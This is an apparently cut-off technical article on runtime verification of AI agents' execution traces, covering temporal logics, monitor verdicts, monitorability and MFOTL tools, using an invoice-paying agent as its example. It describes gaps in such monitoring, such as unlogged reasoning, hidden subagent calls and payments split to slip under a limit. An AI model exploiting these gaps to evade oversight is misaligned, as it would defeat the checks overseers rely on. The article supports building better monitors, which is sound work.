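# Runtime verification of execution traces and its limits for AI agents

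## What runtime verification checks

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that checks what a system did against a precisely written rule. A program called a monitor reads a record of the system's steps and reports whether the record satisfies the rule. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines the field as the study of techniques for deciding whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a correctness property. The method gives precise information about the execution it examines, but *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) notes that its coverage is limited because executions that nobody observed stay unexamined. Researchers have recently applied the method to AI agents, meaning language models that act by calling tools such as email, a database or a payment service.

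The field took shape around 2000, largely at NASA's Ames Research Center. Researchers there had built tools that could prove properties of Java programs with a few million states but failed on large programs. In *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer* (2001), Havelund and Rosu tried to combine the scalability of testing with the precision of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. On a 90,000-line rover control program, their system found a potential deadlock (parts of a program waiting for one another forever) that testing had missed. Havelund later named the commercial tool Temporal Rover as an early inspiration. The first runtime verification workshop met in Paris on 23 July 2001 (dblp, *1st RV@CAV 2001*). In 2008 Leucker and Schallhart's survey set out the field's definitions and its relation to older methods, and in 2010 the workshop became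 a conference.

### Events, runs and traces

Consider an agent that pays a company's invoices. It reads the inbox, looks up past transactions, requests approval and sends money. One execution of the agent on one task, from the first input to the last action, is a run. Suppose that one run leaves this record:

1. Call: read the inbox.
2. Reply: invoice 118 from Alder Print, 1,840 euros, account ending 4471.
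3. Call: find past payments to Alder Print.
4. Reply: three payments, all to the account ending 4471.
5. Call: request approval for invoice 118, 1,840 euros.
6. Reply: approved.
7. Call: send 1,840 euros to the account ending 4471.
8. Reply: payment sent.

Each line is an event, and the whole sequence is the execution trace of the run.

Someone has to decide which observable events matter for a given purpose. Bartocci and colleagues call this set of events the "alphabet" and treat choosing it as part of writing the rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a collection of recorded attacks on agents. One run contains four calls: a database search, a read, a request to confirm a deletion, and the deletion. The monitor's trace has only two events, an approval and a destructive action, because the rule does not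 concern read-only calls.

An alphabet can include too few events or too many. No rule about approvals can work if the alphabet leaves them out. But rules about what comes "next" become fragile when it includes many kinds of events. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light, where a rule that red must come directly after green fails if a pedestrian presses the button between the two. Similarly, a rule that a payment must come directly after its approval would fail if an agent harmlessly checked the date in between.

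### A property is a set of traces

The company's rule might be that the agent sends no money until somebody has approved a payment. For a machine to check this, the rule has to sort every conceivable trace into acceptable and unacceptable. That sorting is all that a property amounts to. Write Σ for the alphabet and Σ* for the set of all finite sequences of events from it. A property P of finite traces is then a subset of Σ*, and checking a run with trace σ means answering one question:

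σ ∈ P ?

The run satisfies the property if σ belongs to the set and violates it otherwise. Systems that never stop also require infinite traces, but the idea is the same. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart identify this check with the word problem, a classical problem of theoretical computer science. Events are letters, a trace is a word, and a property is a language, so the task is to decide whether the word is in the language.

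A property is not the same thing as the text that describes it. Bartocci and colleagues call the text a specification and point out that many specifications can describe one property. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, offers at least two ways to write the approval rule:

G (pay → O approved)

(¬pay) W approved

In the upper formula, G means "at every event" and O means "at this event or an earlier one", so the formula requires an approval at or before every payment. In the lower formula, W is the weak form of "until", so the formula requires that no payment occur until an approval does, but doesn't require that an approval ever occur. Both formulas are satisfied by exactly the same traces.

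Both allow the eight-event trace above and the trace of an agent that reads the inbox and stops. Unfortunately, they also allow a trace in which a single approval, given for invoice 118, precedes forty payments to strangers. A monitor that reports no violation there is working correctly. The problem is the rule, which doesn't tie an approval to a payee and an amount. Expressing that connection requires a logic with variables for data.

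Some reasonable requirements describe a population of runs rather than a single trace, so they are not properties in this sense. For example, no single trace can satisfy or violate the requirement that the agent pay the wrong account in fewer than one run in a thousand.

### Monitors and verdicts

Havelund describes a monitor as a function from traces to verdicts, written M : E* → D, where E is the set of events and D is the chosen set of possible verdicts. For the approval rule, a sensible D has three members: satisfied, violated and undecided. "Undecided" applies to unfinished runs, where later events could still determine whether the rule is satisfied or violated. Leucker and Schallhart also allow richer verdicts, such as a probability that the property holds.

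A monitor for the approval rule needs very little machinery. It keeps one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and records whether an approval has occurred. At each event it does two things:

approved so far ← approved so far OR this event is an approval

violated, if this event is a payment AND approved so far = 0

On the eight-event trace, the bit stays at 0 through event 5. The reply at event 6 sets it to 1, so the payment at event 7 passes. If events 5 and 6 are removed, the payment call arrives while the bit is still 0. The monitor reports a violation at that event, and no later event can undo it.

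The general method for checking rules about the past, which Havelund recounts from the early NASA work, applies the same procedure on a larger scale. The monitor breaks the formula into sub-formulas and keeps two arrays of their truth values, one for the current event and one for the previous event. It computes the new array from the old one and the incoming event, so it never has to store the trace. The work for each event depends on the length of the formula, not on how long the agent has been running.

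### Model checking, testing and grading the answer

Model checking is harder because it must determine whether every execution allowed by a model of the system satisfies the property. If L(S) is the set of all traces that system S can produce, a model checker must decide whether L(S) ⊆ P, whereas a monitor must decide only whether one trace σ is in P. Leucker and Schallhart compare the difficulty of the two problems for nondeterministic finite automata, a simple kind of abstract machine. Deciding whether one automaton's language is included in another's is PSPACE-complete, and the known general methods can take exponential time. Deciding whether an automaton accepts a given word is NLOGSPACE-complete, so it can always be done in polynomial time.

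Model checking answers the harder question, and a positive result also covers runs that have not happened yet. But nobody has a model of the invoice agent that a checker could use. A language model with a bounded context has finitely many states, but far too many to enumerate, and the agent's behaviour also depends on what suppliers write in their emails. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) use the term "black box" for a system that has no reliable model and that people can study only through its executions. Monitoring still works on a black box because it needs only the trace.

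Runtime verification cannot use some of the shortcuts available in model checking. If a finite-state system returns to an earlier state, a model checker can conclude that the system is able to repeat the same loop forever. Leucker and Schallhart warn that a monitor cannot draw this conclusion, because events reveal only part of the state. If an agent reads the inbox twice, the trace contains two identical calls, but the agent's context has grown in between, so its next step may be different.

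Testing is more similar to runtime verification. A tester chooses inputs in advance, such as an invoice with a forged account number, and compares what the system does with what it should do, whereas a monitor checks the system's behavior on whatever inputs arrive. Leucker and Schallhart see the strongest resemblance in oracle-based testing, where the tester supplies only the inputs and a separate program, the oracle, judges the results. A monitor is in effect such an oracle, except that engineers usually generate it from a formula instead of programming it directly. A team can combine the two methods by running the agent on a prepared inbox and monitoring the resulting trace. Monitoring alone does not supply inputs, so if no forged invoice arrives in March, a clean record for that month is no evidence of how the agent handles forgeries.

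Most evaluations of agents grade the final answer, which can miss differences in how the agent reached it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) shows this with two runs of an agent that answers questions about program code. In one, the agent searches the files, reads them and answers. In the other, it gives the identical answer without looking anything up. A grader that checks only the answer marks both runs as correct, while a monitor with the rule "search before answering" flags only the second. The invoice agent can also produce the same result with or without approval. In both cases, Alder Print receives 1,840 euros and the closing message reads "Invoice 118 paid".

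An agent that never pays anybody satisfies the approval rule but is useless. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, therefore treats the "safe success rate" as the main measure of whether enforcement works. This is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without violating the property.

Engineers can use a monitor after a run or during it. In offline checking, the monitor reads a stored log. Kekatos and colleagues, for example, replay recorded runs without starting an agent. In online monitoring, the monitor reads each event as it occurs and updates its verdict. Enforcement also uses the verdict to block or change an action before it is executed. These uses predate AI agents, and *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, by Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, already lists the analysis of stored traces, checking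 during operation, and steering a program back to safety after a violation.

### The agent loop and the events it leaves

How an agent works determines what a monitor can read. An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The model receives a context, which contains its instructions, descriptions of the tools and the history of the run so far, and computes probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. The program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the output is complete. If the output contains a tool call, the program executes the call, adds the reply to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when an output contains no tool call.

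Elkoussy and Perez write down one turn of this loop as a tuple:

c = (n, a, r, i)

Here n is the name of the tool, a the arguments, r the result and i the position in the run. In their description, the model also produces a passage of reasoning, or "thought", before the call at every step, but the tuple does not include it. Similarly, Kekatos and colleagues' monitors read user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, but neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning.

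Commercial software for agents produces roughly the same events. Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit describes one message when a session starts, one for each block of text or tool call from the model, one for each tool result, and a last one with the final text and the cost. A setting determines whether the developer also receives the text of the model's reasoning.

Other gaps are easier to overlook. When the context nears its size limit, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary. It emits a marker when it does this, but the model's context then differs from a complete log. An instruction such as "ask before paying new suppliers" may remain in the log but no longer be in the model's context. An agent can also hand part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent, and only the subagent's final response enters the main agent's context. A monitor that reads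 only that context misses every tool call the subagent made.

The trace doesn't record facts that stay outside the agent's loop. If a manager approves an invoice by telephone, the trace shows a payment without an approval. If the bank reverses the transfer the next day, the trace still ends with "payment sent". Benchmarks have the same weakness. Kekatos and colleagues found no approval events in the recorded runs of AgentDojo, a widely used collection of attacks on agents, so a rule requiring approval could be applied to those runs only by type of action.

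Bollig's notes formalize this consequence using a function obs, which removes from a run everything the monitor cannot observe. If two runs r₁ and r₂ differ only in what obs removes, then obs(r₁) = obs(r₂), and any deterministic monitor must give both the same verdict. A monitor can sometimes infer a hidden fault from a later event that occurs only after such faults. But if a faulty run and a faultless run produce the same observable events to the end, no monitor reading those events can tell them apart. For example, suppose the invoice agent took the account number from past payments in one run and copied it from the email in another. If the numbers agree, the two traces can be identical.

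Strictly, a monitor's verdict applies to the trace. It also applies to the run only if the trace is accurate and contains the events that the rule needs. Even then, one compliant run doesn't show that the agent will always comply. The program draws the model's outputs at random, so the same agent with the same inbox can follow the rule on Monday and make an unapproved payment on Tuesday.

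## What a monitor can conclude before a run has ended

An online monitor has to give verdicts on a trace that is still growing. After event 4 of the invoice run, the agent has read an invoice and looked up past payments, and nobody knows yet whether it will ask for approval. At this point some rules are already settled, others may be settled later, and the rest stay open for as long as the run continues. Which group a rule falls into depends on its logical form, so an engineer can work it out before starting any agent.

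### The language of the rules

Amir Pnueli introduced LTL into computer science in 1977. Its formulas are built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each event. In the eight-event trace, the proposition "approved" is true only at event 6 and "pay" only at event 7. The grammar is short:

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any proposition, X means "at the next event" and U means "until". The meaning of a formula depends on an infinite trace w and a position i in it:

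- p holds at i if the proposition p is true at event i.
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∨ ψ holds at i if at least one of the two does.
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position k ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to k − 1.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first event. The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ", written F φ, stands for true U φ. "Always φ", written G φ, stands for ¬F ¬φ. The weak until used in the approval rule, written φ W ψ, stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

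*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defends the use of infinite traces in monitoring on the grounds that the behaviour continues after the observation ends. This describes an agent in the middle of a run well, but it is a poor description of an agent that has finished, such as one that stops after eight events.

### Three verdicts instead of two

Let u be the finite trace observed so far. Bauer and colleagues define the verdict on u by looking at all infinite continuations σ:

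- true, if uσ satisfies φ for every σ
- false, if uσ satisfies φ for no σ
- undecided, in all other cases

A finite trace with the verdict "true" is called a good prefix, and one with the verdict "false" a bad prefix. Both terms come from Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. Every extension of a good prefix is also good, and likewise for bad prefixes, so a definite verdict is final and the monitor can stop. The definition also requires the monitor to report a violation at the first event after which no continuation can satisfy the rule.

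If a monitor could report only "violated" or "satisfied", either verdict would be misleading at the start of the invoice run. "Violated" would be a false alarm, and "satisfied" would be premature because the agent could still pay without approval.

Because of the third verdict, a monitor can't calculate the verdict on a compound rule from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues illustrate this with two rules on the empty trace. The parts of both rules are undecided when taken separately. But "eventually a, or eventually not a" is true, because every continuation satisfies it, while "eventually b, or eventually not c" is undecided. A monitor therefore has to store more than a verdict for each part.

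### The approval rule, event by event

One method is formula progression. After each event, the monitor rewrites the rule into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. It replaces each proposition by true or false, depending on the event, and X φ by φ. For the weak until, it uses the fact that φ W ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ W ψ holds from the next event on:

prog(φ W ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ W ψ))

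The approval rule is R = (¬pay) W approved. The table applies progression to two three-event traces. Approval comes before payment in trace A and after it in trace B.

| Trace | Event | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1. read the inbox | false ∨ (true ∧ R) = R | undecided |
| A | 2. approved | true ∨ (true ∧ R) = true | true |
| A | 3. pay | true | true |
| B | 1. read the inbox | false ∨ (true ∧ R) = R | undecided |
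| B | 2. pay | false ∨ (false ∧ R) = false | false |
| B | 3. approved | false | false |

Reading the inbox leaves the rule as it was. In trace B the late approval changes nothing, since the remaining formula is already false.

The method depends on the simplification after each equals sign. Consider the rule "the next event is a payment, or the next event is not a payment". Every trace satisfies it, so the correct verdict is "true" before the first event. A simplifier that applies only the elementary identities, such as true ∨ φ = true, doesn't reach that verdict until one event later. Amjad and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that progression produces exactly the three-valued verdicts, provided that the monitor detects every remaining formula that is always true or always false. Detecting all of them is slow, so practical tools use a faster, less thorough simplifier and give some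 verdicts late. The formula can also grow exponentially in contrived cases, although people who have built such tools report that simplifying at every step keeps it manageable in most applications.

The other method does the hard work in advance and produces a small automaton. For the approval rule it has three states:

- Undecided, the starting state. An approval leads to "true", a payment without an approval leads to "false", and any other event changes nothing.
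- True, which no event can leave.
- False, which no event can leave.

Bauer and colleagues construct an automaton of this shape for a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. Their general method first translates both the rule and its negation into Büchi automata, which are machines that read infinite traces. In each machine, it keeps only the states from which some infinite trace can still be accepted. If the events so far lead to no such state in the machine for the rule, no continuation can satisfy the rule and the verdict is "false". If they lead to no such state in the machine for the negation, the verdict is "true". If they lead to such a state in both machines, the verdict is "undecided". Finally, the method makes the machines deterministic, combines them into one and shrinks the result to the smallest possible size.

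Two of these steps can each increase the size exponentially, so the monitor for a rule of length n may need on the order of 2^(2^n) states. Kupferman and Vardi showed that some rules do require a doubly exponential number. Ordinary rules need far fewer. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 54 rules taken from real specifications, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the rule.

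After that preparation, the monitor needs only one table lookup per event, and it always reaches its verdict at the earliest possible event. Progression needs no preparation, and an engineer can read its current formula as a list of the agent's remaining obligations. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses progression to monitor agents built on language models. For a rule as small as the approval rule, either method takes very little computation.

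### Safety, co-safety and liveness

If the company had written its rule with the strong until, (¬pay) U approved, which also requires that an approval eventually comes, the monitor would be the same three-state automaton. This is because the two rules disagree only about infinite traces in which neither an approval nor a payment ever occurs, and a monitor cannot detect the difference from any finite part of such a trace.

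They nevertheless belong to different classes. A safety property is one whose every violation shows up in a bad prefix:

if w violates P, then some finite beginning of w is a bad prefix for P

Conversely, a co-safety property is one for which every satisfying trace has a good prefix. The weak version of the approval rule is a safety property, and the strong version is a co-safety property. If the monitor never reached a verdict, the trace would satisfy the weak rule but violate the strong one.

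In a liveness property, every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite trace can violate it. "Eventually approved" is an example. It is also a co-safety property, since one approval settles it for good. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The strong approval rule splits this way into two familiar pieces:

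(¬pay) U approved = ((¬pay) W approved) ∧ F approved

A monitor can catch an agent violating the first piece but never the second, because the approval might still come.

Safety properties have the opposite weakness. During a run, a monitor can't confirm a rule such as "never pay a blocked supplier", because no event rules out a later violation. It can report only that the agent hasn't broken the rule yet. It can confirm the approval rule only because an approval permanently satisfies it.

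### Rules that stay undecided forever

Now take the rule that every request is eventually answered:

G (request → F answered)

Alamdari and colleagues give a version that suits the invoice agent: a valid invoice must eventually be paid, whether at once or months later. Let u be any finite trace. The rule is violated if u is followed only by valid invoices that are never paid, and satisfied if u is followed only by payments that settle every outstanding invoice. So u is neither a good prefix nor a bad one. Because this holds for every finite trace, the verdict is "undecided" after every event of every run, and the smallest correct monitor has a single state that always outputs "undecided".

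Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad. Once the events form an ugly prefix, the monitor may as well be switched off. A property is monitorable, on their definition, if it has no ugly prefix:

for every finite u there is a finite v such that uv is good or bad

Every safety property and every co-safety property passes this test, and so do some properties that are neither, such as "never pay a blocked supplier, and eventually file a report." An agent that never files its report violates this rule without producing a bad prefix, and no good prefix exists because a forbidden payment could always follow. The rule is still monitorable because, after any finite trace, a payment to a blocked supplier would produce a bad prefix. If a monitor never raises an alarm during a run, the run satisfies a safety property, but it may still violate this rule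 because the agent may never file the report.

Rules that no finite trace can settle are common in practice. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, cites a count of 43 such formulas in a suite of 97. The suite comes from specifications that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected from real projects in the 1990s. Of the 108 formulas labelled as LTL in that collection, 97 were usable, and Bauer and colleagues generated a monitor for each of the 97. Their evaluation reports that 43 of the monitors had only one state, the undecided one, but later in the same article they give the number as 44.

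*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a program to classify the formulas automatically and found that 42 of the 97, or about 43 percent, are non-monitorable. The earlier count of 43 was wrong because that team had misjudged one formula when inspecting monitors by hand. These formulas are rules for conventional concurrent software, and the share could be quite different for rules written for agents.

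For 40 of the remaining 55 formulas, a monitor can only ever report a violation. For 6 it can only report satisfaction, and for 9 it can report either. Chen and colleagues recommend checking which verdicts a monitor can reach before writing any code that reacts to them, because an alarm for a rule that no finite trace can violate will never go off. Their program classified all 97 formulas in 0.07 seconds.

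### Four ways to repair such a rule

The most direct repair is a deadline. "Every request is answered within 20 events" is a safety property, because an unanswered request produces a bad prefix at the twentieth event after it:

G (request → (answered ∨ X answered ∨ X X answered ∨ … ∨ X²⁰ answered))

A monitor for this rule needs little more than a counter that starts at the oldest open request and resets when an answer arrives. But the company now has a different rule. An answer at the twenty-first event is a violation, though the original requirement gave no reason for choosing 20. The counter also stops advancing if the agent hangs and produces no more events, which is one argument for the clock-time limits discussed in the next section. Finally, if the agent requests approval and the run ends two events later without an answer, the verdict remains undecided because the deadline was never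 reached.

For a run that has ended, the natural fix is to drop the infinite continuations and use finite-trace semantics. The definitions stay nearly the same, but positions stop at the last event. "Always" means at every event up to the last, and "eventually" means at some event up to the last. "Next" needs a convention at the last event because nothing follows it; the strong version of the operator is false there and the weak version is true. Every rule then has a yes-or-no answer. The eight-event invoice run satisfies the request rule because the request at event 5 is answered at event 6. If the run had ended after event 5, it would have violated the rule. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) notes that when a monitor can observe the end of a trace, all properties of finite traces become monitorable.

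This is the best repair for an audit of stored logs, but it depends on knowing that the run is over. An agent's software may emit a closing message, as Anthropic's toolkit does, but after a crash that message may never arrive, and the monitor can't distinguish a crashed run from a slow one. The company also has to decide where a run ends. If the agent requests approval in the evening and a manager approves in the morning, whether the rule is satisfied depends on whether the two days are logged as one run.

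Some rules also change meaning on a finite trace. Suppose the agent must reconcile its accounts again and again, written G F reconcile. On an infinite trace, this requires infinitely many reconciliations. On a finite trace, F reconcile must hold even at the last event, and because no events follow, that event must itself be a reconciliation. So the formula is true exactly when the run ends with a reconciliation, which is surely not what the rule was meant to require.

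A third repair keeps the monitor online. RV-LTL, a later proposal by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, keeps the definite verdicts and replaces "undecided" with "presumably true" and "presumably false". The monitor chooses between these two by evaluating the rule as if the run ended at that moment. On the invoice trace, the request rule is presumably true through event 4, presumably false at event 5, when a request is open, and presumably true again from event 6.

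That is more informative than eight undecided verdicts in a row, but the next event may reverse a presumption. Amjad and colleagues repeat an objection about a light that flashes on and off forever. The light satisfies the rule that it must be on infinitely often, yet the verdict changes every time the light turns on or off because it depends only on the last observation. For safety properties, the extra verdicts add no information, since an undecided safety property is always presumably true. "Presumably false" is a useful reminder that an obligation is still unmet, but it is a poor reason to stop an agent, because every compliant run gets this verdict between a request and its answer.

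The fourth repair accepts that part of a rule is out of reach and monitors the rest. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, start from the fact that every property P lies between two others:

C ⊆ P ⊆ S

For a property P, S is the smallest safety property that contains P, and C is the largest co-safety property contained in P. A monitor for S reports exactly the violations of P that a finite trace can reveal, and a monitor for C reports exactly the satisfactions. Together, the two monitors miss no definite verdict. They also detect when no further verdict is possible and can then shut down.

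This does not help with the request rule, because S contains every trace and C contains none, so the monitor shuts down before the first event. It is useful for mixed rules, such as "no payment until approval, and every request is eventually answered", where the monitor checks for a payment before approval and shuts down once approval has arrived.

### What "monitorable" should mean

The mixed rule shows why researchers disagree about the word "monitorable". Any trace in which an approval comes before a payment is ugly, because only the request rule remains. The mixed rule is therefore not monitorable under Bauer and colleagues' definition, and a tool that follows the definition strictly would reject it. But a monitor for the rule can still catch an agent that pays without approval, which is probably what the company cares about most.

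The disagreement goes back to a 2006 paper by Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, who defined monitorability only relative to a given finite trace: can some extension of this trace still settle the rule? Later authors turned this into a definition for whole properties in two ways. Some require a positive answer after every finite trace, others after at least one. Aceto and colleagues think that the second reading is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks intended, although the first is more usual. Stricter definitions require a monitor to find every violation, or every violation and every satisfaction. For infinite traces, the possibilities line up as follows:

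| What a monitor can guarantee | Example of a rule that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|
| It finds every violation and every satisfaction | The first event reads the inbox |
| It finds every violation | No payment until approval |
| A verdict remains possible after every finite trace | Never pay a blocked supplier, and eventually file a report |
| A verdict is possible on some finite trace | No payment until approval, and every request is eventually answered |
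| Nothing | Every request is eventually answered |

The choice matters most when the monitor raises no alarm. For a rule in one of the top two rows, this means that no violation has occurred so far. For a rule in the third or fourth row, the agent may already be on a course that violates the rule without any finite trace showing it. A company that wants to treat the absence of alarms as evidence of compliance therefore needs rules that are safety properties. If it only wants to catch some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, the weakest definition is enough, and rejecting the mixed rule would lose a useful alarm.

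Amjad and colleagues prove that if two rules are monitorable under the middle definition, that of Bauer and colleagues, then so are their negations and their combinations with "and" and "or". Under the weakest definition, however, two rules that each allow some verdict can combine into one that allows none.

Some published claims about these classes are wrong. A frequently cited definition by Yliès Falcone, Jean-Claude Fernandez and Laurent Mounier was claimed to coincide with the safety and co-safety properties. Aceto and colleagues found that it also admits the property "the trace is finite", which is neither. An engineer who relied on the claim could expect a monitor to find all violations, or all satisfactions, of this property, when no monitor can do either.

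What a monitor can conclude also depends on the kind of trace. An agent's run can stop at any event, and a monitor may not see that it has stopped. Aceto and colleagues show that when traces may be finite or infinite, the top row of the table contains only two rules: the one that every trace satisfies and the one that no trace satisfies. This is because a monitor that detects every violation and every satisfaction must already give a final verdict on the empty trace, and that verdict then applies to all traces. The approval rule remains a safety property in this setting, so a monitor can still detect its violations.

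### Limits that have nothing to do with randomness

These definitions depend only on which continuations are possible, not on how probable they are. If the company replaced the language model with a deterministic script that the monitor's builder had not seen, the monitor would give the same verdicts for the same events. It still could not confirm that the script would never pay a blocked supplier or that an open request would stay unanswered.

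A monitor cannot observe future events, but a model of the system can sometimes make up for this. Bollig describes a system that, after some routine events, produces either one error or one harmless signal, and then only routine events forever. The rule is that no error ever occurs. Without a model of the system, a monitor remains undecided after the harmless signal, because the events so far do not rule out a later error. A monitor that has the model reports "true" as soon as the harmless signal occurs.

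The same can work for an agent if ordinary code restricts what the agent can do. Suppose the program around the model permanently withdraws the payment tool once the agent has filed its closing report, and the agent has no other way to pay. A monitor that accounts for this can confirm, at the closing report, that the run will contain no payment to a blocked supplier, whatever tokens the model produces afterwards.

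Randomness matters for a different question, which is how likely each continuation is. Fischer proposes replacing permanently undecided verdicts with predictions and a level of confidence, which requires assumptions about the system that three-valued monitoring does not need. Sampling also limits how much a model of the system can help. A deterministic script has only one possible continuation once its inputs are known, but a language model whose tokens are drawn at random can have many, even when the program, the weights and every future email are known.

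## Rules about data and elapsed time, tested on recorded agent runs

The approval rule used so far lets one approval cover forty payments to strangers. An engineer could try to fix this within LTL by giving every supplier its own propositions, such as "Alder Print approved" and "pay Alder Print", and forbidding payments to anyone else, but would then have to rewrite the rules for each new supplier, and again for each amount. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015) point out in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* that rules can't be translated into propositional logic when their variables range over infinitely many values. The rule has to take the payee from each payment and require an earlier approval of that payee.

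### Adding data and a clock to temporal logic

Metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL, adds variables for the data inside events and time limits on the temporal operators. An event is now a name with values, such as pay(4471, 1840), and it has a timestamp. The company's rule becomes:

G ∀p ∀a (pay(p, a) → ONCE approved(p, a))

For every payee p and amount a, a payment requires an approval of the same p and a at that event or an earlier one (ONCE, written O in the first section). In the invoice run, event 7 becomes pay(4471, 1840), which satisfies the rule if event 6 becomes approved(4471, 1840). The reply at event 6 contains only the word "approved", so the program that prepares the trace must copy the amount from the request and the account number from the invoice. Each of the forty payments to strangers now violates the rule.

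The agent can still pay invoice 118 twice, because the second payment matches the same approval. Adding the invoice number i and a ban on repeating a payment closes this gap:

G ∀i ∀p ∀a (pay(i, p, a) → (ONCE approved(i, p, a) ∧ ¬ PREV ONCE pay(i, p, a)))

PREV means "at the previous event".

Approvals may also expire. In the definition of MFOTL that Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, use for monitoring, every position i in the trace has a timestamp τᵢ, and the temporal operators compare timestamps. With an upper limit b, the operator works as follows:

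ONCE≤b φ holds at i if φ holds at some j ≤ i with τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ b

ONCE is a special case of a more general operator, SINCE, which can also handle withdrawn approvals. The following formula holds if somebody approved the payment within the last 24 hours and nobody has withdrawn the approval since:

(¬withdrawn(p, a)) SINCE≤24h approved(p, a)

### How a monitor keeps track of past values

MonPoly is a monitor for MFOTL that reads either a stored log or a live stream of events. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain that it works on the negation of a rule. For the approval rule, the engineer drops "always" and "for all" and enters a description of a violation:

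pay(p, a) ∧ ¬ ONCE approved(p, a)

At each event, MonPoly computes all values of p and a that satisfy this formula. Each result is a violation, and its values identify the payment that caused it.

To evaluate a time limit, the monitor keeps a table of past approvals with a column for their age. The 2008 algorithm of Basin and colleagues updates this table at each event:

1. Add the time since the previous event to every age.
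2. Delete rows that are now too old.
3. Add a row with age 0 for each approval in the current event.

The monitor then takes the payments in the current event and removes those that have a matching row. Any payment left over is a violation.

This method requires finite tables, which restricts how an engineer can use negation. Infinitely many conceivable payees lack an approval, so MonPoly rejects "not approved(p)" on its own. It accepts the condition next to pay(p) because it then has to check only the payees in the current event. The restriction can cause trouble in ordinary rules. Basin and colleagues discuss one that requires some manager to approve each published report within six days. A direct translation fails because, if nobody approves a report, every possible value of "manager" satisfies the violation formula. The engineer has to rewrite the formula by hand so that it tests only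 whether any manager approved the report.

MonPoly can also count and add up values. In one example, no user may withdraw more than 10,000 dollars within 30 days. Alice withdraws 6,000 on day 10 and 6,000 on day 30, and MonPoly reports a violation with her name and the total of 12,000. Charlie withdraws 2,000 on day 20 and 9,000 on day 60, which is permitted because the withdrawals are 40 days apart. MFOTL works with sets, so the formula has to distinguish withdrawals by their position in the log. Otherwise Alice's two equal withdrawals would count as one and the monitor would miss the violation. An invoice agent that split a large payment into equal parts could get around a limit that lacked this distinction.

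MonPoly can also check deadlines in the future, provided that they are finite. For the rule "every request is answered within an hour", it waits until it has read far enough to decide. The one-hour limit doesn't depend on how many steps the agent takes, unlike the event counter in the previous section. However, MonPoly gets the time only from timestamps in its input, so if the agent hangs, another program has to keep sending time-stamped entries, which may be empty. At the end of a log, MonPoly by default adds an entry with a very late timestamp, as if nothing else had happened. A log that ends ten minutes after a request would therefore produce a violation, even if the answer arrived five minutes later.

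Rules about data also differ from LTL in how much memory their monitors need. *Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties* notes that a propositional monitor needs a fixed amount of memory, whereas the data stored by a first-order monitor can grow with the trace. If a rule accepts approvals of any age, the monitor must keep every approved payee, but a 24-hour limit lets it delete old ones. DejaVu, a monitor for rules about the past, stores the observed values as binary decision diagrams, a compressed representation of sets. According to the tool's description, *DejaVu*, computing the complement of a set also takes little computation in this representation, which is useful for negation.

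Memory is unlikely to be the obstacle to monitoring agents. MonPoly's developers helped Google check logs with more than 26 billion events by splitting the logs and monitoring the pieces separately. In the agent experiments described below, MonPoly needed 8 to 14 megabytes of memory.

A mistake in the monitor could be more serious, because it might silently produce wrong verdicts. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove the algorithm behind their monitor, VeriMon, correct. The proof does not cover the programs that read the formula and the log. VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second on one test formula, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly's original algorithm. When they compared VeriMon with MonPoly and DejaVu on randomly generated inputs, they found corner cases in which each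 of the older tools deviated from the standard meaning of the logic. VeriMon initially supported only part of MonPoly's language, and *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* describes an extended version that supports the rest.

MFOTL cannot express some useful rules about data, such as the rule that a confidential record must never be able to reach a forbidden computer through any chain of open connections. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) show that no single MFOTL formula can state this rule for networks of every size, because the chain can be arbitrarily long. One remedy is to let a rule refer to itself. *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* (2022) adds this ability to VeriMon.

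### The same export at 12 and at 48 hours

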